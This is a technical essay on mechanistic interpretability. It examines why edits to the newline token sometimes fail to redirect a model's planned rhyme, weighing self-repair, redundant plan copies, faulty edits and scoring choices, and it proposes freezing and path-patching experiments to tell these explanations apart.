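Lasting edits at the newline don't prove that the model normally depends on it. Ma and Rui raise this themselves, and note that the newline's state might matter only when a researcher inserts an unusual one. Maar and colleagues have some evidence on this from runs without a plan edit. They blocked attention to the last word of line one, to the newline, or to both, and had Gemma-3-27B write the second line. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one of them blocked, it still planned the rhyme well, although its lines led toward the rhyme most strongly when it could read both. (When they blocked the last word, the newline itself presumably could still read it, since otherwise the rhyme would have had no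 way into line two.)

So either position is enough for Gemma-3-27B to rhyme. This suggests a second copy of the plan, but blocking attention can also cause compensation automatically, because a head's remaining weights grow to keep the total at 1. For example, if a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the newline and 0.3 on "fright", blocking the newline raises the weight on "fright" to 0.75. A patch leaves the newline in place, so it may not have this effect.

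There is weak evidence that something like this happens. Patching "fright" above layer 30 has little effect, which suggests that later tokens normally get little information from it at that depth. Yet the model rhymes well from "fright" when it can't read the newline. The tokens of line two might be reading "fright" in lower layers, or they might be reading it more than usual because the newline is blocked. Or "fright" may always contribute a moderate amount above layer 30, but too little to outweigh an unedited newline. Neither paper tests which explanation is right.

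### Why five heads work when three do not

Ma and Rui also looked for the components that bring the rhyme to the newline. They ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word of line one. They then replaced the top heads' outputs at the newline with the same heads' outputs from the other couplet.

Replacing three heads redirected almost no lines, but replacing five redirected 46%, about three quarters of the rate for replacing the whole state at the best layer. Replacing up to ten heads made little further difference. Replacing MLP outputs in the same way redirected none of 100 lines.

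A stricter test, two-stage path patching, isolates the information the heads take from the rhyme word itself. In the first stage, the researchers run the original couplet with only the state at its last word replaced, so that "fright" carries the state of "fear", and save each head's output at the newline. In the second stage, they run the original couplet again and replace only the chosen heads' outputs at the newline with the saved ones. Any change in the rhyme must have travelled from the last word through those heads to the newline. When the five heads were patched, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, which is 90% of the whole-state result. Patching randomly chosen heads or heads that attend to the comma had no effect.

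The jump between three heads and five looks a lot like self-repair, since the model seems to tolerate the loss of three heads and then suddenly fail. But it could also come from heads that always contribute the same amount. Suppose the original rhyme leads the new one by 8 logits, and each replaced head lowers the lead by 1.6. If these are the only two candidates, the chance of the new rhyme is:

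| Heads replaced | Lead of the original rhyme (logits) | Chance of the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a threshold alone can produce the jump. Every head in this example has the same effect, and no head responds to the loss of another. The rate stays close to zero for three heads only because the original rhyme started far ahead.

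A second copy of the rhyme would also explain the result, if the two heads that remain after three replacements are enough to keep the original rhyme. In practice, this explanation is hard to separate from the threshold explanation, since a model can both have several copies of the rhyme and choose its word by comparing totals.

Compensation could explain the jump only if the remaining two heads contributed more once the top three were replaced. The top three are heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 and head 4 in layer 30, and the remaining two are head 29 in layer 28 and head 5 in layer 30. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Head 29 therefore can't respond to any of the three replacements, and head 5 can respond only to the two in layer 28. MLP layers, heads outside the group and later tokens could also respond. The null result for MLP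 outputs doesn't rule this out, because replacing them on their own tests whether they carry the rhyme, not whether they respond when the heads are replaced.

Another, simpler possibility is that the fourth and fifth heads together carry most of the rhyme. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by attention, which measures where a head reads from but not how much its output matters. Replacing single heads had no measurable effect, so neither head can carry most of the rhyme alone, but Ma and Rui don't report replacing just those two.

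With path patching, the rate fell to 47% with ten heads replaced and 32% with fifteen. Compensation doesn't easily explain this, because replacing more heads leaves fewer to make up for the loss, so the rate should rise or stay the same. A second copy or a threshold wouldn't explain a fall either. Some of the fall may be noise, since there were only five pairs of first lines.

### Self-repair in models where edits last

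Gemma models show compensation in other experiments, including the counterweight neuron that Ahmad and colleagues found in Gemma 2 and the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured. Yet Gemma 2 9B is one of the two open models where newline steering clearly works. If this compensation also acts on rhymes, it isn't enough to make the edit fade. Self-repair alone therefore can't explain why newline edits fail in other models. Those models would have to repair much more strongly than Gemma does, or differ in some other way, such as not relying on the newline.

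A newline patch at all layers redirected 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B. Compensation may account for the failures, but the model may also fail to rhyme even when the edit works, so we shouldn't expect 100%. Patching the last word at all layers redirected 85%. If we take that as a realistic maximum, the newline patch falls short by 18 percentage points, which would be a difference of about one logit if the old and new rhymes were the only candidates.

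A fixed second copy could easily account for that much. Let $N$ be how much the newline adds to the original rhyme's lead over the new one, and $W$ how much comes from other sources, such as "fright". A patch replaces $N$ with $-N$, so it changes the lead by $-2N$. If the effect is proportional to the strength $m$ of the edit, the lead becomes

$$\text{lead} = W + N - 2mN$$

with $m = 1$ for a patch and $m = 1.5$ for the steering vectors that Ma and Rui used. Take $W = 1.3$ and $N = 2$. The original rhyme leads by 3.3 logits without an edit, trails by 0.7 after a patch and trails by 2.7 under steering. The chance of the new rhyme is then 67% with the patch and 94% with steering, close to what Ma and Rui found, although their two experiments used different lines. No component compensates in this example.

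Now suppose instead that there is no second copy, and later components cancel a fixed share $\rho$ of any change at the newline:

$$\text{lead} = N - 2mN(1-\rho)$$

With $N = 3.3$ and $\rho = 0.39$, the leads are again 3.3, −0.7 and −2.7. A model that cancels 39% of the edit and a model that cancels none of it would produce the same rhyme rates at every edit strength. The shortfall in Gemma-3-27B could therefore reflect substantial compensation or none, and varying the edit's strength wouldn't reveal which.

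## The case that the edit itself missed

A newline edit can also seem to fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. The newline might hold a plan that the edit missed or changed too little. Or the edit might have worked, but the researchers' score didn't detect the effect.

### Features that write a word and features that carry a plan

A transcoder feature has an encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder, which is the vector the feature adds when active. Lindsey and colleagues started from a line Claude had written and traced back to the features that led to it. When they injected features for planned words on 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. Jacopin had no tracing tool for the open transcoders, so he searched the decoders for features that promote English words, then grouped the features by pronunciation.

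This search finds features that make the model say a word immediately. These features may be poor at changing a plan, because at the newline they push the model to start the line with that word, as happened with "around". This objection isn't decisive, because Lindsey and colleagues describe the features at Claude's newline as ordinary features for the planned word.

Jacopin also checked whether the features he suppressed were active in the first place. If a feature has activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, setting it to $-s$ changes the stream by

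$$(-s - a)\,d$$

When $a$ is zero, the edit removes nothing and only adds $-s\,d$. This happened at the final prompt token, the most effective position, in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The edit that appeared to suppress one rhyme and inject another was therefore steering with two added vectors.

The features Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the newlines in six of the seven setups. In the seventh, which used Qwen3-1.7B, two were weakly active. Suppressing them there while injecting the new feature didn't raise the injected word's probability at any of the eight strengths he tried. This test came closest to repeating the original experiment, but it covers only one poem.

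The choice of injected feature also mattered a great deal. In one Qwen3-0.6B setup, the top feature of the new rhyme group raised the probability of "myself" to 3.5 times its baseline, while the feature whose decoder pointed most closely toward "myself" raised it to 33,860 times the baseline. In other setups the broader rhyme-group feature did better, by a factor of three, so there is no simple rule for choosing. A single failed injection is therefore weak evidence, but these results don't show that a better feature would have worked at the newline, because the edits were most effective at or next to the final token.

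*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* selected features by what activates them, looking for ones that respond to short tokens from several different words, since these probably represent a sound. Steering these features redirected rhymes, but the models were larger than Jacopin's, and the edit may have included the last word of line one.

### How strong the edit should be

Jacopin tested strengths from 0.5 to 100. The best value was 25 in the main Gemma and Llama setups, 5 in one Qwen3-1.7B setup and 1 in one Qwen3-0.6B setup, where every further increase weakened the effect. Using one strength for all models would have made some look unresponsive. Lindsey and colleagues don't give a numerical strength, and the multipliers in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* came from a manual search.

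Steering vectors built from averages have a similar problem. When Jacopin rebuilt the vectors of Maar and colleagues, the vectors had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 changes the two models' states by very different amounts. This may matter less than it seems, because the length is the distance between a model's average states for two rhyme families, and a multiplier of 1 always moves the state by exactly that distance.

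The strength of the edit alone doesn't explain Jacopin's null results. When the prompt ended just before the rhyme, no newline edit raised the injected word's probability at any of the eight strengths. When the model wrote the whole line, Jacopin used only one strength per setup, either 10 or 25. The edit was strong enough to change the text in Gemma and Llama, but it may have been too strong, because forcing "around" into first place could hide a subtler effect on the rhyme.

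### Small changes that later layers absorb

Models tend to ignore small changes to their internal states. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this by rotating a state $a$ toward a chosen direction while keeping its length constant:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle of rotation and $\hat{d}$ is a unit vector at right angles to $a$. The experiment made this change at layer 2 and measured how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. The stream hardly moved at small angles and moved more at larger ones. Researchers call the flat part of this response an activation plateau. It appeared in all six models tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

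*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same behaviour when one prompt's state is gradually changed into another's. The output barely changes within a region and then changes sharply at its border. The borders are sharper in larger models and absent in models with random weights. A plan edit that stops short of the border would fade even if it pointed in exactly the right direction.

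An edit's effect also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2024 that GPT-2's output is more sensitive to differences between real states than to random directions, and *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports a similar result for very small changes from layer 3 onward. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions could be about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones, measured by the change in output probabilities. A steering vector that misses the plan's direction might therefore have very little effect.

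They also tested whether models are especially sensitive to directions that stand for a concept, such as gender or wealth. If so, an even mixture of two such directions should need a larger push than either one alone. They describe this with an exponent $p$. For two equally sensitive directions, the mixture has to be

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

times as large. At $p = 2$ there is no difference. Concept directions had a median of 2.3, which works out to a push about 5% larger, while random directions came out at about 2.0. The preference for concept directions is therefore real but small, although the researchers think imperfect directions make it look smaller than it is.

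Damping overlaps with active compensation. If later layers write something that cancels the change, they are actively compensating, even if they would do the same to any small disturbance. But some neurons respond only when their input passes a threshold, and a small change may not push the input that far, in which case nothing responds to the edit. The plateau measurements don't distinguish between these two mechanisms. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret plateaus as possible error correction, but they also consider that the model may have learned a general robustness in training.

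Damping is a weak explanation for the differences between rhyming models. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B both have activation plateaus, but steering at the newline changes the rhyme only in Gemma. For damping to explain the failure in Llama, its plateaus would have to be much wider than Gemma's, or its steering vector much further from the plan's direction. The plateau experiments also used prompts of only five tokens and didn't test whether a change lasts until the model writes a word several tokens later.

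### Scores that exaggerate or hide an effect

The probability of "myself" rose 33,860-fold, but only from about 0.0000003 to 0.009, so the model still almost never wrote the word. Its log-odds rose by 10.4 but were still 4.7 below an even chance. In another setup, the probability rose to 157 times its baseline but was still only 0.0000045. Random features could also raise the probability of common words such as "that" by a factor of 10 to 200. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the probability itself, the baseline and what the model writes.

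A score that counts only whether the target becomes the top word can miss an edit's effect. In Jacopin's earlier paper, replacing the whole state at the supposed planning site lowered the model's preferred word by 9.72 logits, but the target word, which had started about 25 logits behind, never came first. The drop isn't evidence of a plan, though, because an edit that simply disrupted the model could also cause it.

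Rhyme counts can mislead when the injected word itself counts as a success. In Jacopin's test with "around", the apparent rise in redirected lines came partly from lines that ended in "around" itself, so he recounted the 720 lines in each condition in several ways:

| Which lines count as ending in the new rhyme | No edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|
| All lines ending in the rhyme family | 21 | 38 |
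| Final word is not "around" | 17 | 23 |
| "Around" does not appear before the final word | 20 | 4 |
| Same, with no word used three times and at least four different words | 20 | 0 |
| "Around" does not appear anywhere | 17 | 0 |

The table doesn't support Jacopin's conclusion that steering removed redirected rhymes the model would otherwise have produced by itself. With the edit, 703 of the 720 lines contained "around", so the last row leaves only 17 lines to count. At the unedited rate of about 2.4%, we would expect 0.4 of those to end in the new rhyme, so finding none is unsurprising. The second row is a fairer comparison because it keeps lines that merely start with "around", and the rise from 17 to 23 could easily be chance. The stricter counts do remove the apparent success, but the reversal comes mostly from which lines they exclude. Jacopin chose these criteria after seeing the data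 and labels the recount exploratory.

### Subspace patches that use a dormant pathway

An edit can also make a model look as if it uses a plan when it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of a state. To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a unit vector $v$, one computes

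$$u_B' = u_B + (v \cdot u_A - v \cdot u_B)\,v$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two states. This changes the output if the states differ along $v$ and if later components respond to $v$. The problem is that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of $v$. One part differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output. The other part could influence the output but is dormant, meaning that it has nearly the same value on both prompts.

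Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the output equals the input, and only $h_3$ carries it. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly, even though the network normally makes no use of $h_1$ or $h_2$.

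They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. The first column of results shows how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the researchers patched | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
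|---|---|---|
| Whole state of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP as a whole did slightly more to help the right answer than to change it, yet one direction inside it removed nearly half the lead. MLPs are especially prone to this problem. This one has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone.

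In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They take $h_3$, the direction that carries the input in the toy network, and apply the test of removing its ineffective part. Patching only what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also rule out the correct direction. They also criticise the score, because a patch that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half its lead without changing what the model writes. In their view, flipping 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing in the MLP.

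Their toy calculation is a good reason not to rely on that test alone, but it doesn't explain why the trained direction had a much larger effect than the whole MLP state, which contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. For the GPT-2 MLP, that opposing effect would have to be roughly 55 percentage points.

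They also found that the training objective causes most of the excess. The usual objective rewards ever larger effects, so it selects directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally offset. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way in the last state before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across 14 models. Inside the network, trained directions also had effects where patching the whole state had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention. A trained direction applied at a newline could therefore change a rhyme even if the model doesn't normally use that newline.

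The successful newline edits didn't use directions trained for their effect. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline's whole state also redirected the rhyme, which rules out this error. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B comes from steering, which can add more of a signal than the model ever produces.

### Whole states from a minimal pair

When two prompts differ only in the rhyme word (a minimal pair), a researcher can patch the whole state from one into the other without choosing a feature, direction or strength. Ma and Rui note that a whole state can carry conflicting context, and that patching part of it might then work better. A minimal pair should have little such conflict, because the patch doesn't bring in an unrelated context.

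The design also provides a check on the code. The two prompts have identical states before the word that differs, so patching there should change nothing. In Jacopin's experiment, 136 of 420 lines had the original rhyme both with and without this patch. An earlier version of the code failed the check, which revealed a bug.

Another useful check is whether the effect depends on the content of the inserted state or whether any disturbance would produce it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares a state from a matched prompt with a random vector of the same length. This control is stricter than Ma and Rui's vector of zeros, which also changes the state's length.

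Damping could still affect these patches, because the two states may be very similar. The angle between them was about 22 degrees in Jacopin's most dissimilar pair. Rotating a layer-2 state in Gemma 2 9B by 20 degrees was enough to change the subject of a sentence, so some of Jacopin's pairs may differ too little to leave a plateau. But if the model normally chose its rhyme from the newline, the natural difference between the two states would have to be large enough to change the rhyme. Damping could then hide the patch's effect only if another source, such as the last word of line one, kept the state from crossing the plateau's border.

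Even after a minimal-pair patch at the newline, the model can still read "fright". Tanyel and Ayvaz tested two versions of a film-review prompt that differed in two words. Patching either word alone at layer 2 changed the answer about half as much as patching the whole layer, because the model could still read the other word.

Jacopin also counted how often the original rhyme survived a patch, but Ma and Rui report only how often lines switched to the new rhyme. In the 13 models where their newline patch failed, the newline could still supply part of the original rhyme's lead without this showing in their score.

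## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A newline edit that leaves the rhyme unchanged fits all four explanations. They differ in what should happen when a researcher also edits the rhyme word or stops later heads from responding to the edit. A toy model makes these differences easier to see. It uses invented numbers and doesn't come from the literature.

### A toy model with two routes

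Suppose a language model has to choose between the original rhyme and a new one. The rhyme margin, $M$, is the original rhyme's lead in logits, so the model keeps its rhyme as long as $M$ is positive. Rhyme information can reach the end of line two through the newline, or directly from the last word of line one. Let $n$ be $+1$ when the newline carries the original rhyme and $-1$ when it carries the new one, and define $w$ in the same way for the rhyme word. Editing a source flips its sign. The margin is

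$$M = a\,n + b\,w + c\,\frac{w-n}{2}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the newline route and $b$ the strength of the direct route. The last term is a backup that also reads the rhyme word. It adds nothing when the two sources agree, and supports the word's rhyme with strength $c$ when they disagree.

| Explanation | Strengths | No edit | Newline edited | Newline edited, direct route frozen | Rhyme word edited late | Both edited |
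|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan stored | b = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Second copy | a = 2, b = 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Active compensation | a = 4, c = 5 | 4 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Faulty newline edit | a = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the frozen run, everything that later tokens receive from the rhyme word, including the backup's contribution, keeps its value from the unedited run. "Late" means the researcher changes the rhyme word after information from it has reached the newline, so the newline still carries the original rhyme. In the last row, the newline edit does not flip $n$, and there is no direct route.

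The newline edit alone can't separate a second copy from compensation, because both leave a margin of 1. Editing the rhyme word as well doesn't help. With $a = 4$ and $c = 5$, the formula becomes

$$M = 4n + 2.5\,(w-n) = 1.5\,n + 2.5\,w$$

which also describes a second copy with strengths 1.5 and 2.5. That second copy would give 4, 1, −1 and −4 in the four runs without freezing, exactly as the backup does. Of these five runs, only the frozen one tells them apart. The second copy still gives 1, while the model with the backup drops to −4.

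The late edit of the rhyme word distinguishes a missing plan from a faulty edit. The margin flips to −4 if the model was reading the rhyme word, and stays at 4 if it was reading an intact plan at the newline. A model that reads both is harder to recognise. If the strengths are 2 for the newline plan and 3 for the rhyme word, and the newline edit misses, the five runs give 5, 5, 5, −1 and −1. Changing the rhyme word lowers the margin only to −1 instead of −5, so something else must still support the original rhyme.

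The margins in real models are probably larger than these. With two candidate words, a margin of 1 would produce the new rhyme in 27% of samples. In the 13 models where Ma and Rui found no effect from patching the newline, at most 7% of lines ended in the new rhyme, which would correspond to a remaining margin of at least 2.6.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that interpretability methods will systematically miss causes when several are present and each is sufficient alone. Philosophers call such redundancy overdetermination, and a second copy strong enough to decide the rhyme is an example. Compensation is closer to preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps another from acting.

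*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example of preemption in which a lender turns Alice down because she is a woman and never runs the credit check, which she would have failed. Changing only her gender doesn't get her the loan, because the lender then runs the check. The paper uses Joseph Halpern's remedy of holding some variables at their actual values while changing another. If we hold the check at "not failed" and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause of the refusal. Freezing applies this remedy to a plan edit by keeping the backup inactive.

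### The compensated share

The frozen run shows how far the edit would have moved the margin without a response from the backup. The compensated share is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{edited}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{frozen}}} = 1 - \frac{4-1}{4-(-4)} = 1 - \frac{3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

This gives us the reference value that the usual measure of self-repair lacks, since a newline edit has no direct effect on a rhyme several tokens later. The original rhyme leads by 4 and the edit would reduce that margin by 8 without compensation, so any compensated share above 50% keeps the rhyme ahead. For the second copy, the share is $1 - 4/4 = 0$. If no plan was stored or the edit missed it, the margin doesn't change in either run, so the share is undefined.

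In Pythia-12B, Gupta and colleagues found that ablating the name-copying heads lowered the score by 0.58 logits normally and by 0.88 with the responding heads frozen, so the responding heads offset 34% of the drop. But that experiment removed a signal and measured the response at the same token.

The share can also be negative. When *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* boosted features for a planned word such as "accountant", the edit had a weaker effect on the preceding article if the model's other features were frozen. On balance, those other features were helping the edit, not compensating for it. The frozen run can show only whether later components, taken together, oppose an edit or pass it on.

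We should also be careful about averaging shares across prompts. Rushing and Nanda found that dividing self-repair by a head's direct effect often produced extreme values that they couldn't interpret, and the same can happen here. Suppose the edit moves the margin by 3 normally and 8 when frozen on one couplet, and by 0.5 and 0.1 on another. The shares are 62.5% and −400%, which average to −169%. Adding up the movements before dividing gives a more sensible $1 - 3.5/8.1 = 57\%$. It's best to report both movements too, so that readers can see when a share comes from dividing by a very small number.

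### Scoring the margin on fixed words

To use these tests on a real model, a researcher needs a score that changes even when the rhyme doesn't. One option is to compare all the words in the original rhyme family, $R_{\text{old}}$, with all those in the new family, $R_{\text{new}}$:

$$M = \log \frac{\sum_{v \in R_{\text{old}}} e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v \in R_{\text{new}}} e^{\ell_v}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of word $v$ at the point where the model is about to write the rhyme. This is the log of how much more likely the original family is than the new one. A single run gives the margin exactly, with no sampling noise. For example, if an edit lowers the margin from 5 to 4, the chance of the new rhyme rises only from 0.7% to 1.8%. Jacopin's newline patching experiment, which could detect redirect rates of about 1.4%, would probably miss this change.

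The margin has its own weaknesses. Some words take several tokens, and many unrelated words may share the same first token. Jacopin found that an error in handling Qwen3's tokens had made his code measure the probability of "self" instead of "myself". The final normalisation can also shrink or stretch the margin, so it's worth holding the normalisation's scaling factor constant in at least one version of each run. The margin compares only two rhyme families, so it can miss an edit that pushes the model toward a third.

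The words leading up to the rhyme have to stay the same too, because new words could lead back to the original rhyme or toward the new one. The researcher can give the model the same second line in every run, without its last word, and measure the margin there. This rules out recovery through new text and lines up the token positions, so the researcher can copy a head's output from one run into another.

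Ma and Rui held only the first few words of line two fixed, while Jacopin held fixed the whole fourth line of his four-line poems in 36 runs, using four combinations of model and transcoder. He took the line the model had written without an edit, steered at each position in turn, and measured the injected word's probability where the rhyme should go.

| Setup | Typical probability, newline steered | Typical probability, best position steered |
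|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, main transcoder | 0.000067 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger transcoder | 0.0000011 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00064 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0000028 | 0.009 |

These are medians across runs. The best position was inside that fourth line in all 36 runs. At the newline, the probability stayed between 0.86 and 1.24 times each run's usual level, a difference of at most about 0.2 logits.

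So the newline edits in these small models fade even when the model can't recover by writing different words. The result also counts against partial compensation. A backup that restored 62.5% of the effect would still leave 37.5% of it in the margin, but Jacopin found almost no change. Either compensation was nearly complete or there was little to compensate for. However, the edit used transcoder features that might have missed a plan, and the score followed one word instead of a rhyme family. Jacopin's whole-state patches avoid the first problem, but he reports their effect on the rhyme only as counts of sampled lines. Measuring how they change the margin on fixed words would be an easy and useful next experiment.

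Fixed words can also hide an effect, because a line written for the original rhyme may fit only one ending. If line two is "and hoped that dawn would end the", "night" is a natural ending whatever information the newline carries. It's better to test both the original line and one written under the edit, each with the edit on and off. Comparing the two lines with the edit off shows what the words contribute, and comparing on with off for the same line shows what the internal change contributes.

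*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* ran this design on Qwen3 models. With steering off, the models ended nearly 100% of the original lines in the original rhyme, compared with nearly 60% of the steered lines. The steered words may weaken the original rhyme, but the choice of couplets makes the gap hard to interpret. Margins would show how secure the rhyme was in each case.

### Freezing attention to the rhyme word

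*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) treats freezing as a special case of patching. The researcher edits an earlier state, then sets a later component to the value it had on the same text without the edit. For a newline edit, we want to freeze the information that flows to later tokens from the rhyme word, but not the information that flows to them from the edited newline.

This is easier than it sounds. The rhyme word comes before the newline, so a newline edit can't change any of its internal states. The only thing that can change is how later tokens use them, starting with the attention they pay to the word. For a head at token $t$, we can therefore freeze one term:

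$$h_t^{\text{frozen}} = W_O\left(A_{t,w}^{\text{clean}}\, W_V x_w + \sum_{i \neq w} A_{t,i}\, W_V x_i\right)$$

Here $A_{t,w}^{\text{clean}}$ is the head's attention to the rhyme word in the unedited run, and the other terms respond to the edit as usual. The researcher would do this for every head at every token after the newline, since a token in the middle of the line could relay information about the rhyme to later tokens.

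Before freezing anything, a researcher can check whether attention to "fright" rises after the edit. If it doesn't, later tokens aren't re-reading the word more than usual. What they read could still affect them more strongly, or an MLP layer could counteract the altered newline. The formula above would leave both kinds of compensation in place, so a low compensated share from this run alone wouldn't rule out either one.

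Finding those other responses requires freezing more components, which can stop the edit from reaching the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, freezing MLP layers 30 to 39 would make a newline edit seem to do very little, but only because the edit reaches the output through those layers. A reasonable approach is to freeze attention to the rhyme word first, then add suspected responders in small groups and report the share for each version.

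The measured effect of one component on another depends on which components between them are frozen. Wang and colleagues freeze the attention heads in between but recompute the MLP layers and normalisation, so their measurement still includes any compensation by those MLP layers.

A frozen run is also abnormal, because a head's attention weights may no longer add up to 1. In the earlier example, an edit shifted a head's weights to 0.36 on the newline, 0.48 on "fright" and 0.16 on everything else. Freezing the weight on "fright" at its original 0.3 brings the total to 0.82, and later layers may never have received output computed from such weights.

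Rushing and Nanda's warning about abnormal states after an ablation also applies to freezing. The frozen components can't compensate, but the rest of the model may respond to the mismatch between the two runs.

Two controls can help detect this. The researcher can freeze an equal number of heads that attend little to the rhyme word, which should change the result much less. They can also patch the newline from a couplet with the same rhyme and freeze the direct route as before. The margin should then barely move, and a large drop would mean that something other than a change of rhyme is affecting the frozen run. Jacopin used a same-rhyme patch as a control without freezing, so this would be a small extension of that work.

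None of the rhyme studies described here has combined a newline edit with this kind of freezing. The closest test, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, froze features but measured only the next token.

### Path patching

Path patching gives a cleaner way to separate the routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it using a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The network's output is

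$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. They give each path its own copy:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

A researcher can then set $x_3$ to the value from another prompt and leave the other three alone, which tests only the path through both layers. With ordinary patching, changing the output of $f_0$ affects two paths at once.

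In the toy model with a backup, the newline also has two paths. Some heads carry its rhyme to the end of the line, while the backup checks whether it agrees with the rhyme word. If we write these as $n_1$ and $n_2$, the margin is

$$M = 4\,n_1 + 2.5\,(w - n_2)$$

Flipping only $n_1$ gives −4, the same as the frozen run. Flipping only $n_2$ gives $4 + 5 = 9$, more than doubling the original rhyme's lead, because the backup responds to a disagreement that the carrying heads never received. A plain second copy has no such path, so no change to the newline could raise the margin in this way. Such a rise would be strong evidence of compensation. The researcher doesn't have to freeze the backup to run this test, but does have to find it first.

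Ma and Rui used path patching to show that five heads carry rhyme information to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. But they isolated only the path into the newline and left all later components unfrozen. Their redirect rate of 57% therefore includes the effect of any compensation by those components, so it corresponds to the "newline edited" column of the toy table, not the frozen one.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also note that path patching can show that a set of paths is sufficient without showing that it is complete. They give the example of several identical components that decide the output by majority vote. Any majority of them can explain the output on its own, even though the rest also vote. So even if a researcher finds that the route through the newline is enough to produce the rhyme, a second copy of the plan could still exist at the rhyme word.

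Averages can also hide effects. If an edit lowers the margin by 2 on half the couplets and raises it by 2 on the rest, the average change is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measuring the size of the difference on each example before averaging. For plan edits, the sign also matters because it shows which rhyme gained, so it makes sense to report the full distribution of signed changes. The results also apply only to the kind of text tested, and five pairs of couplets are a very small sample of it.

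### Blocking attention to the rhyme word

Another test removes the direct route. The researcher stops every token in line two from attending to "fright", but lets the newline read it as usual. In the toy model, neither the direct route nor the backup then contributes anything:

| Explanation | No edit | Rhyme word blocked | Rhyme word blocked and newline edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan stored | 4 | 0 | 0 |
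| Second copy | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Active compensation | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Faulty newline edit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the model stored no plan at the newline, blocking leaves it with no preference for either rhyme. If the newline holds one of two copies, blocking reduces the margin, but it stays positive. If the model compensates, blocking has no effect until the newline is edited, because the backup is inactive before then. The unedited run, where the newline and the rhyme word don't conflict, therefore distinguishes a second copy from compensation. The last column shows whether the newline edit works once the alternative is blocked.

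Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B, and the model still planned its rhymes well. This is consistent both with the model keeping a second copy of the plan and with it relying mostly on the newline. Telling these apart would require measuring the margin, which could drop from 5 to 2 with hardly any change in how often the model rhymes. It would be more useful to block attention from later tokens to the rhyme word in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where newline patches fail. If those models then stopped rhyming, that would support the explanation that they never relied on the newline.

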